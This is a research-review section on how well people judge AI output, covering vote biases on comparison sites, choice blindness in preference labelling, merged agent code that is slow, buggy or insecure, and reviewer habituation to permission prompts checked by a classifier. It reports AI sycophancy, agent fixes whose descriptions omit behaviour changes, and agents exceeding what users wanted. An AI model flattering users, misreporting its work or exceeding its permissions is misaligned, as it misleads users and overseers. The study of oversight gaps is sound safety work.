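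Votes between chatbots show a similar pattern. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) report on more than 80,000 votes on compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French Ministry of Culture. An answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival was 13.9 percentage points more likely to win. Their comparison holds the pair of models fixed, so the reason can't simply be that stronger models write more. This doesn't prove that voters reward padding, because a longer answer may cover something the shorter one leaves out.

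Rankings can adjust for length by adding it to the formula that turns votes into scores. In the formula from the first section, the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores. The adjusted version adds a term for length:

log-odds that A wins = r(A) − r(B) + b × ln(length of A / length of B)

Fitting this formula to the votes gives each model a score r that applies at equal length, while b captures the effect of length. For closely matched models, the French figure corresponds to a b of about 0.56. If two models had equal r but one wrote answers twice as long, that model would then win about 60% of their votes instead of 50%. A ranking without the length term would put it about 67 points ahead on the scale used for chess ratings. The formula can include headings, bold type and bullet points in the same way.

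The adjustment treats useful content the same as padding, so a model whose answers are longer because they include a warning the user needed loses deserved credit in the adjusted ranking. It also works only for features that someone can count, and a confident tone or scholarly style is harder to count than length. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people handle errors in model output, concludes that fluent language and citations strongly shape people's evaluations and can mask factual mistakes. The adjusted scores still measure approval, since adjusting for length doesn't make anyone check the facts.

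### Answers that suit the user

People may also approve an answer because it agrees with or flatters them. Hosking and colleagues cite 2023 work by Mrinank Sharma and others, who found that optimising models for human preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The flattering ChatGPT update described in the first section is a well-known example.

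People often fail to notice flattery. In the interviews for *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), 34 participants compared manipulative replies with neutral ones across eleven scenarios. They recognised the manipulation in 83% of cases overall and in 91% of cases where the reply favoured a particular brand, but in only 50% of cases of excessive flattery. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly did not consistently do better. The interviews didn't measure how often people would vote for the flattering reply, but voters are unlikely to correct for flattery they don't recognise.

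The experiment by Zheng and colleagues measures approval more directly. Among participants who had answered the assistant's questions, the faulty paragraph sometimes dealt with a matter the assistant had asked about and sometimes with one it hadn't. For example, if a user said they would rather install a lock alone than hire someone, the reply might propose a lock for self-installation that would arrive a week too late. Participants accepted 60% of the replies when the fault concerned something they had been asked about, but only 43% when it concerned something else. They also named the fault less often when they had been asked about the matter, in 23% of cases against 37%.

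People may have seen their own wish reflected in the paragraph and stopped checking. The assistant had followed their wish about installation, but that was no evidence that the delivery date was right. The study's design can't fully distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that people consider a topic settled once they have discussed it. Either way, the assistant's attention to the user made its errors harder to find, even without flattery.

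### The same answer, shown differently

Tone, length and agreement are properties of the answer, so one can always argue that they are related to its quality. That argument doesn't apply to a case Chen and colleagues found, in which the wording stayed the same.

Visitors to compar:IA compare two anonymous replies, much as on Chatbot Arena. They can vote for one, call them equal, or give either a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In March 2026, the site began storing answers to save money. When a model had recently answered the same prompt, the software chose at random between replaying the stored answer and requesting a fresh one. Fresh answers appeared on screen as the model wrote them. The developers had meant stored answers to appear gradually too, but a quirk in their code shortened the pauses. The median stored answer took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, compared with 4.3 seconds for the median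 fresh answer.

The researchers identified 11,699 answers that could have been shown either fresh or as replays. In 1,005 votes, the visitor picked a winner and at least one of the answers came from this group. Replayed answers won 22% of the time against fresh ones. Comparing answers to the same prompt, the researchers estimate that a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4). They also found 265 stored texts that had received votes in both forms. Those texts won 57% of their votes when visitors watched them being written and 29% when they appeared at once.

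Visitors attributed these choices to the answers' content. Even when the text was the same, they were 23 points less likely to tag a replayed answer as complete, 12 points more likely to tag it as superficial and 7 points more likely to tag it as incorrect. Replays also received 62% fewer thumbs-up and 86% more thumbs-down than fresh answers from the same model to the same prompt. Contrast with a neighbouring answer that was still appearing may explain some of this, but a smaller penalty remained when both answers were replays. The effect was nearly as large without prompts about dates and current events, so stale information can't explain it.

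The site's designers had expected that speed, if anything, would help an answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may credit visible work, or that text is easier to follow when it appears at a readable pace, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Slowness alone didn't help in 324,029 other conversations with only newly generated answers, where an answer that took unusually long for its length was no more likely to win.

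Ten prompts account for 62% of the answers in the replay comparison, and many of those are short questions such as the capital of France, so the exact size of the effect may not carry over to other sites. Most leaderboards are not necessarily wrong in this way, because the effect cancels out if every model's answers appear gradually, as they do on most chatbots. It would distort a ranking if one model's answers came from storage more often than another's. The finding matters more for interpreting the votes, because when a visitor tags an answer as incomplete, a good part of that judgment can come from something unrelated to the text.

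### Swapped choices

If people's reasons for a vote are unreliable, they may not notice when someone else changes the vote, which psychologists call choice blindness. In the classic experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, and most of them explained why they had picked it. Wu (2026) repeated this in *Aligning to Illusions* with the kind of task that produces training data for chatbots.

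Fifty online participants read pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each pair. The next page showed the chosen response and asked them to justify their choice. Four times per participant, the page instead showed the rejected response under a heading that identified it as their choice. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

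The experiment undermines the idea that each choice reflects a firm preference that the person could defend later. Participants matched the labels already in the dataset only 56% of the time, when coin flips would match 50%. The dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement between themselves and their annotators. The 91% figure is not an error rate, however. The original choice may have been a good one, and nobody swaps the labels in a real project. The page also showed only one response, with nothing to compare it to. Some participants may have noticed the switch and not mentioned it, and 40% showed some awareness in a final questionnaire that something had been wrong.

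Wu then tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model. Instead of using the participants' labels, he took the existing dataset and randomly swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to half of the pairs, then trained two reward models of different sizes. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The usual measure, how often the model ranks a pair correctly, fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of labels were swapped.

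Some algebra shows why. If a share e of the labels flips at random, a response that people would prefer with probability p will win a share p′ of the labels:

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e) × (p − ½)

If 10% of votes are flipped at random, a response that should win 88% of the time wins about 80%. It stays ahead at any flip rate below 50%. Given enough data, random flips therefore weaken the training signal without reversing it, but errors that most voters share can reverse it, and training can then amplify those errors.

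Real labeling mistakes probably aren't spread evenly across the pairs either. They should be more common when two responses are close, and Wu found that swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. He also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. With half of the labels swapped, which leaves pure noise, the picks were no better than random, but the reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. This last test judged quality with the reward model trained on the original labels, so it measures damage relative to those labels, not the truth. Even the model trained on noise favored longer responses.

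### How far raters agree, and where crowds do well

Ordinary raters often disagree, and how much depends on the question. In *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), 468 crowdworkers judged 900 chatbot responses on matters such as whether the assistant had corrected misinformation or left an important decision to the user. Each response received about five ratings. The agreement between one rater and the average of the others was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These raters had a detailed list of faults and had to explain each one they found, far more guidance than a voter on a comparison site gets.

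Hosking and colleagues found higher agreement on more concrete questions, from 0.64 for factual errors, which take work to find, to 0.94 for whether the response had refused to answer, which is visible at a glance. They used a different statistic, which tends to stay high when a fault is rare, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with the 0.32, though their order within the study is still informative.

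Researchers have the same difficulty when the categories are vague. When two of the researchers on the Stack Overflow study first labelled answers independently, their agreement was 0.45, so low that they rewrote their definitions before continuing. The two people who sorted the written requests for Zheng and colleagues knew exactly what the planted fault was, and their agreement on whether a request named it was 0.98.

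Crowdworkers judge well when the text contains all the evidence they need. Those in Hosking and colleagues' study rated a response to the wrong prompt below the one shown beside it more than 97% of the time. People can also get the overall comparison right while missing many individual errors. The programmers in the Stack Overflow study rated the human answers 4.4 for correctness on average and ChatGPT's 3.2, and preferred the human answer 65% of the time. The researchers had found ChatGPT wrong in about half of the cases, so that preference was sound on average. Prejudice may partly explain it, since the programmers could tell which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time.

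A majority vote is more accurate than a single voter, provided the voters' mistakes are independent. Suppose each voter picks the better of two answers 63% of the time. The majority of five voters will be right about 73% of the time, and the majority of 101 more than 99%. But if 60% of readers believe a confident wrong answer, the majority of 101 voters will choose it about 98% of the time.

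## How often do programmers approve code that is wrong or insecure?

Code should be easier to judge than prose because programmers can run it, but a run covers only the inputs someone tried, and programmers often approve code before running it. The strongest evidence about faults in how approved code works comes from changes that researchers re-ran after a project had merged them. Of 30 such changes meant to make software more efficient, nine brought no real gain or made things worse. There is good evidence that working code is often insecure, but much less about whether the people who approved it had checked for vulnerabilities.

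### What an accepted suggestion shows

When a programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion, it shows that they wanted the text in their file at that moment. They may believe the code is correct, want a rough draft to edit, or find it easier to read in place and plan to delete it if it is wrong. Rejections are just as ambiguous, since a programmer may reject a correct suggestion because it appeared while they were thinking about something else.

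The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept, so it also depends on which suggestions the tool displays. Suppose a tool shows 100 suggestions and programmers accept 30, including only 2 of 40 unpromising ones. If its developers stop showing unpromising suggestions, programmers accept 28 out of 60, and the rate rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the code.

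Something similar may explain much of the Cursor result in the first section, where the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Programmers benefit from fewer interruptions, but that isn't evidence that the suggested code is better.

Committing code, which saves changes to a project's history, is a later and more deliberate choice than pressing a key. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from open-source developers who had opted into public logging, and traced which committed lines the agents had written. Users committed 59% of what the agents wrote and left out about 30%. The agents replaced another 8% themselves.

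In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. Users kept 65% of the agent's work in these sessions, a larger share than in other sessions. The researchers suggest that the agent's output may have been better targeted or that users may have examined it less, so the larger share alone doesn't show that the code was better.

An AI classifier labelled 45.7% of turns as ones where these users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure, and they interrupted it in another 4.5%. Much of the code they committed had therefore been through some criticism, but they could only criticise the faults they noticed. They were also early adopters who had agreed to publish their logs, and may be more careful than most developers.

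### Code that programmers would rather work with

Programmers who read code closely may still prefer the less correct version, and this isn't always a mistake, because that version may be easier to maintain. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) had three models build the same Python project in 14 prompts. The program had to work out an evolutionary tree of several species from their DNA. The researchers fixed errors that stopped the programs from running, applied seven tests, and asked volunteer developers to review one version from each model. Ten responded. At the end of the review, the researchers asked them which version they would choose if they had to work on it.

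| Model | Tests passed by the version shown | Developers who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 5 of 7 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 of 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 7 | 6 |

Szych and Schwerk suggest that people may prefer code that is less correct but better structured and more readable. Reviewers complained that the GPT-4.1 version had poor comments, a chaotic structure and hard-coded values that should have been settings. They were more positive about the other two versions.

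The researchers call their results exploratory, and a six-to-four split is very weak evidence, since a fair coin lands heads at least six times in ten about 38% of the time. The tests were also questionable. All nine of the models' attempts failed the same two, and the researchers think ambiguous prompts may be the reason. They had also meant to show reviewers each model's most correct attempt, but the Claude attempt they showed passed two tests when another had passed three.

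What a developer's choice means also depends on the question they were asked. A developer may choose the Claude version without believing that it works, because they expect to fix five failures in clear code sooner than two in code they find hard to follow. That would be a sensible choice about future work, and it would become a false approval only if someone shipped the program because of it.

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-IF*, looked for the same tension in a much larger body of votes. They gave 31 models two scores. The functional score was the share of programming problems on which a model's code passed all the tests. The instruction-following score measured how often the code obeyed an added request about style or structure, such as keeping lines to 79 characters or limiting the number of branches in a function. The researchers then combined the two:

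combined score = α × instruction following + (1 − α) × functional score

They compared the result with ratings from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), whose coding section had collected over 800,000 votes. On everyday programming tasks, the combined score tracked the ratings best with a weight α of 0.4 and the rank order of the models best with a weight of 0.7. Instruction following alone had a correlation with the rank order more than 0.1 higher than correctness alone did. On contest problems, correctness alone predicted the rank order better.

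Part of the mixture's advantage is guaranteed because Zhong and colleagues picked the best weight after seeing the ratings. The options included 0 and 1, so the best mixture could never do worse than either score alone. They report a clear margin, but a test on models not used to choose the weight would be more convincing. The comparison is also made at the level of whole models, so a model that follows style requests well may win more votes for other reasons. The voters typed their own prompts and weren't judging the instructions in the benchmark.

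The result is still plausible, because voters can more easily see whether an answer did what they asked than whether it handles an empty list. Zhong and colleagues also cite Copilot Arena, where programmers pick between two snippets of code. Its rankings correlated weakly or even negatively with scores on popular tests of functional correctness. That might mean programmers overlook errors, or that the tests don't resemble the code programmers write.

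Following reasonable requests is part of good work, so it is not a mistake to vote for code that does. But Zhong and colleagues found that such requests can make code less correct. When they added five instructions to a prompt for an everyday task, the share of problems solved fell by an average of 5.8% of its original value. When they added the instructions one at a time, as a user does in conversation, models followed more of them but the average drop was 9.3%, enough to take a model from solving half of the problems to about 45%. Someone who keeps asking for visible improvements may therefore like the code more even though it works less often.

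### Merged fixes that nobody measured

Merging a pull request should involve more thought than voting for a snippet. Changes meant to make software faster are a good test of whether it does, because a change that doesn't speed up the program can still leave its answers correct and pass its ordinary tests. Reviewers can only tell whether the change worked by measuring the program's performance.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 pull requests in which six coding agents tried to fix performance problems in public projects. Of the closed requests, 57% were merged, half of those within about 1.2 hours. Only 15% of the merged fixes came with any measurement of the performance gain.

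Reviewers often did not check even reported measurements. In one case, the agent Devin reported cutting the running time of a scheduling function from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds, and added a performance test. One maintainer (a person who looks after the project) suggested a stricter limit for the test, and another approved the change. The first maintainer merged it after 1.1 hours, and nobody reported rerunning the comparison.

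To test whether such merges improved performance, Qi and colleagues rebuilt the software as it was before and after each of 30 merged fixes. They ran the same operation at three sizes, twelve times per version at each size. A fix passed if it cut the operation's running time at the largest size by at least 5%, and by more than chance would explain. If the agent had claimed a particular gain, the measured range also had to reach it. Eighteen fixes passed, three helped but by less than claimed, and nine failed. Of those nine, six made no real difference and three made the operation slower.

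The researchers also generated tests for the changed lines to see whether the new code still behaved like the old. In 14 of the 30 cases, the new code behaved differently in a way the description hadn't mentioned, and in 10 of those it failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. One fix to a Java library made lookups 4.8 times faster in a collection of 600 items, but the new search could miss an item if the program had added items in descending order. A reviewer who approved this change after timing it would have confirmed the speed-up but missed the bug.

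The tests that came with the fixes offered little protection. In 17 of the 28 cases where the researchers could check, the tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the fix had achieved anything. One test in the wider collection allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that took the old code 0.041 milliseconds, so it would have caught a slowdown only if the code had become over 2,000 times slower. In four cases, the fix's own tests failed on the code the project had merged.

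Qi and colleagues picked fixes that they could rebuild and run in isolation, which favours small changes whose gains disappear easily. They warn that this may overstate the share of failures, so the numbers shouldn't be read as an error rate for merges in general. The numbers don't give a false approval rate either, because that would require knowing how many bad fixes the projects rejected.

The researchers re-ran 23 rejected fixes. Six achieved at least half of the gain their descriptions claimed, or a 1.2-fold gain if the description gave no number. Four achieved less, and 13 showed no improvement that the researchers could credit to the described change. The rejected fixes all came with a measurement and faced a looser standard than the accepted fixes, often on a small workload that an AI agent had constructed. The two sets of results therefore can't be combined to measure sensitivity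 or compared to show that maintainers keep the better fixes.

### What decides a merge

The best predictor Qi and colleagues found of whether a project would merge an agent's performance fix was the share of earlier agent pull requests it had merged. Projects that had merged at most 40% of them merged 33% of the performance fixes, and projects that had merged over 90% merged 84%. The kind of problem and the presence of tests or a measurement made no detectable difference once the researchers took other factors into account. Projects seem to differ more in how readily they approve fixes than in how well they tell good ones from bad, though some may receive better work from agents.

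One pair of pull requests shows how little the code can affect approval. The AI agent Devin proposed deleting two lines from the project crewAI because they duplicated text sent to the language model. The request received a comment announcing a review by "a crew of AI Agents", but nobody approved it, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the request within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

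Deletions made up a median of 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones, and the difference held when comparing fixes from the same agent or the same project. Qi and colleagues also gave an AI judge 40 pairs of fixes, one merged and one rejected, from the same project and agent, without telling it the outcomes. The judge picked the merged fix in 33 pairs and rated it easier to read and trust in 31. This fits the idea that programmers favour tidy code. However, some merged fixes may have become tidier during review, and the outcomes may have been in the judge's training data.

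The person who merged the fix was often the person who had asked for it. Users of Codex, Cursor and Claude Code generally open pull requests from their own accounts. Of their agents' fixes that were merged, they merged 81% to 95% themselves. Of 306 such merges, 209 came within an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no written comment from anyone. The owner of an audio display library took four minutes to merge a 19-line Codex fix that was supposed to save frequency data so that zooming wouldn't require a new calculation. The display looked right, but the code still repeated the calculation whenever it drew the display from the audio, because it never saved the value it compared the current audio with.

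A programmer can check a change without commenting, so a merge with no comments doesn't show whether anyone read the code. Qi and colleagues cite other recent research which found that most pull requests from agents receive no human review. For many merges, then, there may have been no review whose accuracy could be measured.

### Code that works and can still be attacked

Security faults are harder to notice than missing speed-ups, because the program can do everything its users want. Suppose an online shop lets customers look up their orders by email address. An agent writes this line to build the database query:

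`query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"`

The programmer types ann@example.com and sees Ann's orders. An unknown address returns nothing, as it should. Both tests pass, and the demonstration goes well. Then an attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` into the box, and the database receives this:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The attacker's first quotation mark ends the address early, so the database treats the rest of the text as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, and the attacker gets every customer's orders. This is an injection attack. The usual defence is to send the address separately from the command, so that the database treats it as data whatever it contains.

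In the demonstration, the safe and unsafe versions behave identically. Functional tests check how a program handles expected inputs, but its security depends on inputs that an attacker chooses. An ordinary test might expose the fault by luck, since an apostrophe in a customer's address, as someone called O'Brien might have, would cause an error. A reviewer who knows the pattern can also spot it by reading the line, but neither possibility helps someone who tries the page a few times and approves it.

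Some security flaws don't show up in a program's output, even during an attack. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a password check that an agent wrote for the web framework Django. The function gave the right answer, but when there was no usable password to check, it returned immediately instead of spending the usual time on a dummy calculation. An attacker could time the replies to work out which usernames existed, and then target those accounts.

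The researchers took this example from SusVibes, a benchmark they built from 186 features in open-source Python projects. A human programmer had once written each feature with a security hole that someone later fixed. Zhao and colleagues removed the feature and asked a coding agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. They then used two sets of human-written tests as gold labels, one for function and one for security. They checked the security tests by hand and rewrote any that required one particular solution.

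Claude 4 Sonnet in the agent framework SWE-agent produced working code for 57% of the tasks, the highest rate of any setup, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. About 79% of its working solutions were therefore insecure. The table shows averages calculated from the study's results for its three agent frameworks.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is vulnerable |
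|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51% | 10% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 10% | 31% |
| Kimi K2 | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 6% | 11% |

No human reviewer took part in this study. If a reviewer had approved exactly the solutions that passed the functional tests, the last column would be that reviewer's approval gap in percentage points. Zhao and colleagues report that over 70% of the working code was vulnerable. The figure was about 76% across all twelve setups combined, but it ranged from 59% to 86% in individual setups.

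With so many faulty candidates, even a fairly good reviewer would approve many of them. If someone reviewing the solutions from the setup that solved 57% of the tasks caught half of the vulnerable ones and never rejected secure code, they would approve about 34 solutions for every 100 tasks, and 23 of those would be vulnerable. They would have to catch 97% of the vulnerable solutions to reduce that share to one in ten.

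The benchmark deliberately includes only tasks on which a person had already made a security mistake, so its results don't give the rate of insecure code in ordinary programming, where many tasks offer little opportunity for such a mistake. The results also don't show that agents are worse than people, because the original human versions would all have failed the security tests. The models date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

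However, newer models won't necessarily close the gap. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the share of tasks with working code more than doubled and the share with secure code rose from 6% to 10%, but the share with working but vulnerable code nearly tripled. On the tasks that all four models solved, 30% of the older model's solutions were secure, compared with 21% of the newer model's. After such an upgrade, a user who judges code by running it would get more programs that are secure, but also many more insecure ones that look just as good.

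Asking for secure code didn't help much. The agents' instructions already included a general reminder about security. When Zhao and colleagues also told the best setup which type of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share that worked at all fell from 57% to 55.4%. When they instead had the agent pick the likely weaknesses from a list before starting, 14.5% of solutions both worked and were secure, and 50% worked at all. Most of the working code would still be vulnerable, though a user who adds "make it secure" to a prompt may feel safer.

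### Whether anyone looked, and how sure they were

Saying that programmers approve insecure AI code can involve three separate claims: that the code is insecure, that the reviewer missed the vulnerability, and that the reviewer was confident the code was safe. SusVibes supports only the first, since no one reviewed the agents' work.

The sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected bear more directly on the second claim, because real users committed the code. The researchers used Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns without running it, as the gold label. They scanned each project before and after a commit and counted the new warnings. Vibe-coded work introduced about 3.8 times as many warnings per committed line as code people wrote themselves, and about 3.2 times as many as code people and agents wrote together.

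Semgrep's warnings are a weaker gold label than the tests in SusVibes. Some of the patterns it flags are harmless in context, and it can easily miss a fault like the password timing leak. These errors would matter less to the comparison if they affected all the code equally, but people may give agents more of the kinds of work for which Semgrep has many rules. Developers also weren't randomly assigned to a way of working. The 3.8 figure therefore describes a difference in the committed code, and the agents may have caused only part of it.

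A commit also doesn't show what its author noticed. They may have missed the vulnerability, never read the code, or seen the risk and accepted it in a hobby project that no one else uses. Baumann and colleagues define vibe coding by who wrote the code, though the term usually means accepting code without reading it closely. The most common type of user in these sessions, at 37%, corrected the agent meticulously. So people who didn't care what the agent wrote can't entirely account for the higher rate of warnings.

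One of the merged fixes that Qi and colleagues re-ran changed a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests. After the fix, a blocked client could get through once more than 1,024 clients were active, and an attacker who controlled enough connections might be able to exceed that number on purpose. The fix's description didn't mention this change, and its tests didn't cover it. The project approved a real fault, but here too the merge alone doesn't show whether someone looked at the code and missed the fault or nobody looked. More time or skill might help a reviewer who missed it, but if nobody looked, the project needs someone to do the review.

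Testing the second claim directly would require showing programmers code with a known security flaw and recording whether they approved it. Testing the third would also require asking how confident they were. Wen and colleagues did both for functional errors, but none of the security studies described here collected verdicts or confidence ratings.

Satisfaction with AI-written code is a poor measure of its security. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the news site The Information in which about 75% of respondents said they were vibe coding, and 90% of those found it satisfactory. Someone can be satisfied with an order page that works without having considered injection attacks. Their approval would be accurate about everything they had considered, but it wouldn't show whether the page was secure.

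## Do reviewers grow less careful as approvals pile up?

Reviewers probably do grow less careful, but this explains only part of what they miss. One experiment showed people a dangerous command at different points in a session. They refused it about 17% of the time early on and about 5% of the time after many prompts, so most people approved it even early on. Studies of code review also found that reviewers approve more and comment less over several months. Those studies had no verified record of which code had errors, so they can't show whether reviewers were missing more of them.

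### Rare targets and long watches

Psychologists had two reasons to expect a decline long before anyone reviewed AI output. One is that people often miss things they rarely find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to report whether each of a series of crowded pictures contained a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

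Experience doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers. The usual explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they don't expect to find anything. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, more than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss are in areas they never looked at directly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

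Reviewers may also become lenient for a good reason. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2, which is quite high, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible. Under the bell-curve assumptions, the best approval threshold is:

t = −ln(share correct / share wrong) / d′

If half of the outputs are wrong, t is 0 and the reviewer approves 16% of the wrong ones. If only 1% are wrong, t is −2.3 and the reviewer approves 90% of them. Even so, the reviewer makes about one mistake per 100 outputs, compared with 16 if the threshold had stayed at 0.

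This leniency makes sense only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If approving a wrong output does 99 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the best threshold is 0 again. Someone who approves an agent's commands may well be in that position, since nearly all the commands are harmless but a bad one can destroy a lot of work.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried in later work, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. The only change that helped people find more of the rare targets was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if people had become more willing to report a target but no better at telling the pictures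 apart.

The other reason to expect a decline is that attention fades during a long watch. In 1943, Norman Mackworth began studying why British radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He had people watch a pointer step around a clock face and report its occasional double steps. The test lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive for that long. Psychologists call this increase in missed signals the vigilance decrement. A review, *The vigilance decrement*, mentions an early experiment in which people responded more slowly as the session went on but improved after an interruption at 40 minutes.

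The rare-target effect is probably a better comparison for code review than vigilance experiments are. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that the signals in vigilance experiments soon disappear, while a medical scan stays on the screen until the expert moves on. Pull requests and permission prompts also stay on the screen, so a reviewer who misses an error is more likely to have stopped looking too soon than to have looked away at the wrong moment.

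### One dangerous command among many

In the August 2026 post about its new default for coding agents, Anthropic describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked with a coding agent in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

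The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The post reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. The rest of the table follows from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
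| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier stopped on its own. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too, so a person added little as a second check.

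Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The post doesn't report how many testers saw a dangerous command that late, or whether the timing was random. With 100 testers, the 95% interval for a 5% refusal rate would be roughly 2% to 11%. Testers who got that far may also have clicked faster from the start.

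Even if the build-up of prompts caused the whole decline, it would account for a small part of the problem. If every tester had stayed as alert as they were early on, approvals of the dangerous command would have fallen from 86% to 83%.

The post gives no false rejection rate for the testers, so we can't calculate their sensitivity (d′). If they also refused 14% of the harmless prompts, they couldn't tell dangerous commands from safe ones at all. If they refused 3%, the share of all prompts that users reject in production, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their threshold about −1.5, which is very lenient.

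The same gap makes the decline hard to interpret. Suppose testers refused 3% of harmless prompts early in a session. If the rate later dropped to 0.5%, they would still be as good at recognising danger, but less willing to refuse anything. If it stayed at 3%, their d′ would have fallen from about 0.9 to 0.2. A warning that makes people stricter might help in the first case, but in the second they would need to look at the commands more closely.

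Anthropic sells the product that these results favour, and it published them to justify a change to it. The testers had little reason to protect a project that wasn't theirs, so developers might be more careful with their own files. But people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, so real users might miss more when the danger is subtle.

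The classifier's 89% also depends on the choice of commands. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure, but the experiment compared it with people who mostly weren't reviewing carefully.

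The rare-target effect could help explain why users approved 97% of permission prompts in production but rejected 39% of plans, since people who often find something to change in a plan have a reason to keep reading plans. But users might be equally careful with both and find more wrong with plans. A user can also reject a sound plan because they changed their mind about what they want.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. People who were tired of approving prompts may have changed these settings once instead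 of approving later prompts carelessly. The 97% approval rate doesn't include the commands these settings let through.

### The same reviewers over several months

Reviewers also approve a larger share of pull requests as they gain experience, though a pull request gives them more to look at than a single command. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used about seven months of data from 2025 on 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in public projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the share that approved the change rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the share that requested changes halved to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

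In the same projects, approvals of agents' pull requests rose while approvals of human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. That suggests reviewers came to trust agents in particular, rather than becoming more lenient with everyone. This trust may have been reasonable, since the companies behind the agents updated them during 2025, but Yu and colleagues didn't directly measure whether the code improved.

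In a separate regression for each reviewer, experience predicted approval better than the passage of time did. But a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, so with as few as ten reviews from a person, the regression can hardly distinguish the two effects.

Yu and colleagues see the drop in comments as a sign that reviewers were inspecting the code less. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points left about half a comment less per review, while those with stable approval rates commented as much as before. But reviewers could also comment less because they find fewer problems. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes time waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

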